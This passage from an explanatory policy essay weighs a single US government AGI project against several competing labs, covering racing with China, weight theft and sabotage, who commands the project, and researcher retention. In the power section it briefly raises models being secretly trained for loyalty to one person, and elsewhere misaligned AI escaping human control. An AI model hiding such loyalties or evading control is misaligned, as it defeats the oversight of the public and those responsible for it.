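Hadshar and Davidson expect China to respond in this way, though they accept it might lack the chips to keep up. They also think a project founded to beat China would be politically harder to stop at the crucial time. In *AI 2027*, China starts to combine its leading companies' work in 2026. That has not happened, so an American merger might provoke a Chinese project that would not otherwise exist.

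*Against racing to AGI* (2025) identifies four assumptions behind the wish to race: AGI may come soon, it would give its owner a decisive military advantage, national security depends on which country gets that advantage, and another country is racing or soon will be. The United States could make the last assumption true by acting on it.

*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) instead supports a partnership between companies and a group of allied governments, led by the United States. Other countries would have less reason to fear it than a purely American project, and it might have a clearer lead. But it would be harder to secure, because more governments would take part.

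After China merged its train makers, Siemens and Alstom tried to merge too, and rivals may respond to a merger of US AI labs in the same way. European regulators blocked the Siemens-Alstom merger, but they could not block a merger of Chinese AI labs. The stakes were also much lower for trains, where a price war only reduced profits. If careless development of AGI could cause a catastrophe, even slightly less racing would be very valuable, and slightly more could be disastrous.

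### Security

A trained AI model consists of a very large set of numbers called weights, and anyone who copies them can run the model without paying to train it. Aschenbrenner doubts that any private company could keep the weights from Chinese intelligence. He wants the government to vet researchers, monitor them constantly and guard the data centres. He expects the discovery of Chinese spies in the labs to be one of the most likely triggers for the project. Hastings-Woodhouse cites a RAND report that also says stopping a determined state might be impossible without government help.

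But the government could help several labs improve their security without merging them, by lending them security staff or setting standards that all of them had to meet. Together, the labs would still have more systems to protect than a single project would, and each would have less money to spend on security.

Forethought accepts that a single project would probably be harder to steal from. But the project would also be a more valuable target, so attacks might come earlier and be more serious. If it grew larger than all the separate labs combined, it would have more employees and buildings to protect. Hadshar and Davidson therefore think merging might do more to stop criminals and weaker states than to stop China. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) raises the related concern that countries will justify consolidation as "security" while the rivalry behind it concentrates risk and makes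 agreements harder to verify.

The government put the Manhattan Project's bomb designers on an isolated site at Los Alamos, New Mexico, and censored their letters, but Klaus Fuchs and Theodore Hall still passed information to the Soviet Union. The first Soviet bomb, tested in 1949, closely followed the American design, but Soviet engineers had needed years to produce the plutonium for it. A country that stole an AI model would need only enough chips to run it, so a single theft could end the US lead much sooner.

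In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Center for AI Safety director Dan Hendrycks, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI, opposed a Manhattan Project for AI because they thought it would provoke sabotage. They argued that China would try to sabotage the project rather than wait for the United States to gain a permanent advantage, first by hacking and perhaps eventually by attacking data centres, and that a huge remote site would be easy to find. They expected the same threat to restrain every country and called this "Mutual Assured AI Malfunction", after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction.

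Their argument is partly against racing in general, since China would also have reason to sabotage a private lab that was close to a decisive advantage. The government could protect one site with air defences more easily than a dozen. But if an attack succeeded, several labs in different places would be more likely to keep some of the work going.

### Public and private command

Aschenbrenner argues in Situational Awareness that without a government project, a few chief executives would control something as dangerous as a nuclear arsenal. He thinks they might even be able to overthrow the government. He argues that elections, courts and officers who refuse illegal orders have long restrained the American military, while the labs' own safeguards failed their first test. That test came in November 2023, when OpenAI's board, which had a duty to put the public before investors, dismissed Sam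 Altman and reinstated him within five days.

Nuclear weapons are a less reassuring example than Aschenbrenner suggests. Gibbons points out that the president alone can decide to launch them. Members of Congress have proposed limits on that power, and most Americans say in polls that they are uncomfortable with it. She sees the same problem in the labs, where one person can decide to release a powerful model. Moving the decision from a chief executive to a president would make it more accountable to voters but would not by itself give anyone else a say in it.

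Power is also the main reason Hadshar and Davidson tentatively judge a single project harmful, though they stress that they are very uncertain. With several labs, outsiders can buy advanced AI from competing sellers, and each lab has experts who could notice and expose wrongdoing at another. A single project would have fewer such critics and closer ties to the president, and it could keep its best models to itself. Somebody could also secretly train the models to be loyal to one person, and fewer outsiders could detect it. Forethought warns that this would make a coup easier.

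Anthropic's refusal to accept the Pentagon's terms shows that an independent company can withhold its technology from the government. In a single state project, employees could object or resign, but no independent company could do this. Supporters of public command may approve, because they think elected governments should decide how to defend a country. Their argument depends on whether Congress and the courts could supervise the project in time.

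Hastings-Woodhouse takes no position on centralising but proposes safeguards in case it happens. Congress would create a board of technical experts with legal power to stop a new model's training. Researchers could report dangers through a protected channel, and a team separate from the project's managers would estimate the risk of catastrophe at each stage. Hadshar and Davidson suggest limiting the project to training and testing basic models, which many private companies could then adapt and sell.

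They object to relying on such rules because a government could later change or ignore them. A lab with competitors has to keep selling good products to survive, whereas a monopoly shares its technology only because a policy requires it. But competition may also fail to spread power. If AI begins to do most AI research, the leading lab could improve too quickly for any other to catch up. Forethought thinks the government could prevent this by making the leader sell cheap access to its models, or sell slightly older ones to its rivals.

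The weight these dangers deserve depends partly on how likely AI is to escape human control. Hadshar and Davidson think there is a less than 10 percent chance of catastrophe from misaligned AI, meaning AI that pursues goals its makers did not intend. They acknowledge that many people put the chance higher. Someone who puts it at 50 percent, and thinks a single project would handle the risk better, could reasonably accept a larger risk of tyranny.

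CGE is a relevant precedent because state ownership gave the company more influence over the French government. The French telephone administration could at least keep CGE in check, because it was almost the only buyer of telephone exchanges and understood what it was buying. A US AGI project would have no such buyer, and its customers abroad could not vote for the government that ran it.

### Whether a single project is inevitable

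Aschenbrenner titled his conclusion "The Project is inevitable; whether it's good is not". He could be right, because training a leading model may become so expensive that only one organisation can afford it, and a government that sees AI as a weapon may insist on controlling it. If he is right, people who dislike the idea of a single project would do better to design a good one than to oppose it.

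Neither reason implies a single project. If AGI costs $100 billion to train and earns $250 billion, two labs that split the revenue would each earn $125 billion and still cover their costs, so rising costs need not leave only one lab. Forethought also notes that governments often control military technology through contracts with several companies. The events of 2026 fit this view better than Aschenbrenner's, since the US government found that it could influence which models the labs released without merging them.

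### Whether the researchers would stay

A merger can transfer computers and model weights, but much of a lab's expertise is tacit, meaning that its staff learned it from experience and never fully wrote it down. For example, a researcher who has seen dozens of training runs fail may recognize the early signs of trouble. The project would need such people to stay and explain their methods to former rivals.

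The labs' employees might not agree to join a merged project. When OpenAI's board dismissed Altman, more than 700 of its roughly 770 employees threatened to move to Microsoft. In 2018 thousands of Google employees signed a letter against a Pentagon contract to analyse drone footage, and Google let the contract expire. Under Aschenbrenner's proposal, employees would be constantly monitored and have less freedom to leave than they did at either company.

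Security rules could also exclude people who wanted to join. MacroPolo's *Global AI Talent Tracker* found that in 2022 more than a third of the leading AI researchers at American institutions had taken their first degree in China. In June 2026 the government issued an order against Anthropic's models that was meant to keep them from foreign nationals, according to BNN Bloomberg. A project with a similar rule for staff could lose many of its best researchers, and some of them might go to work for the country it was trying to beat.

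After the mergers of 1960, British aircraft engineers had few employers to choose from at home, though some moved to the United States. AI researchers are more mobile, and the best can raise money to start their own companies. But a government that controlled most of the country's AI chips could leave them few to work with outside the project. Hastings-Woodhouse suggests that this might amount to a ban on training rival models, though it is doubtful that the law would allow it.

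Researchers might also join willingly if they thought the danger was real. Many physicists at Los Alamos had fled Europe and feared that Germany would build the bomb first. Unlike those physicists, however, many AI researchers would have to give up a competing laboratory or shares worth millions of dollars.
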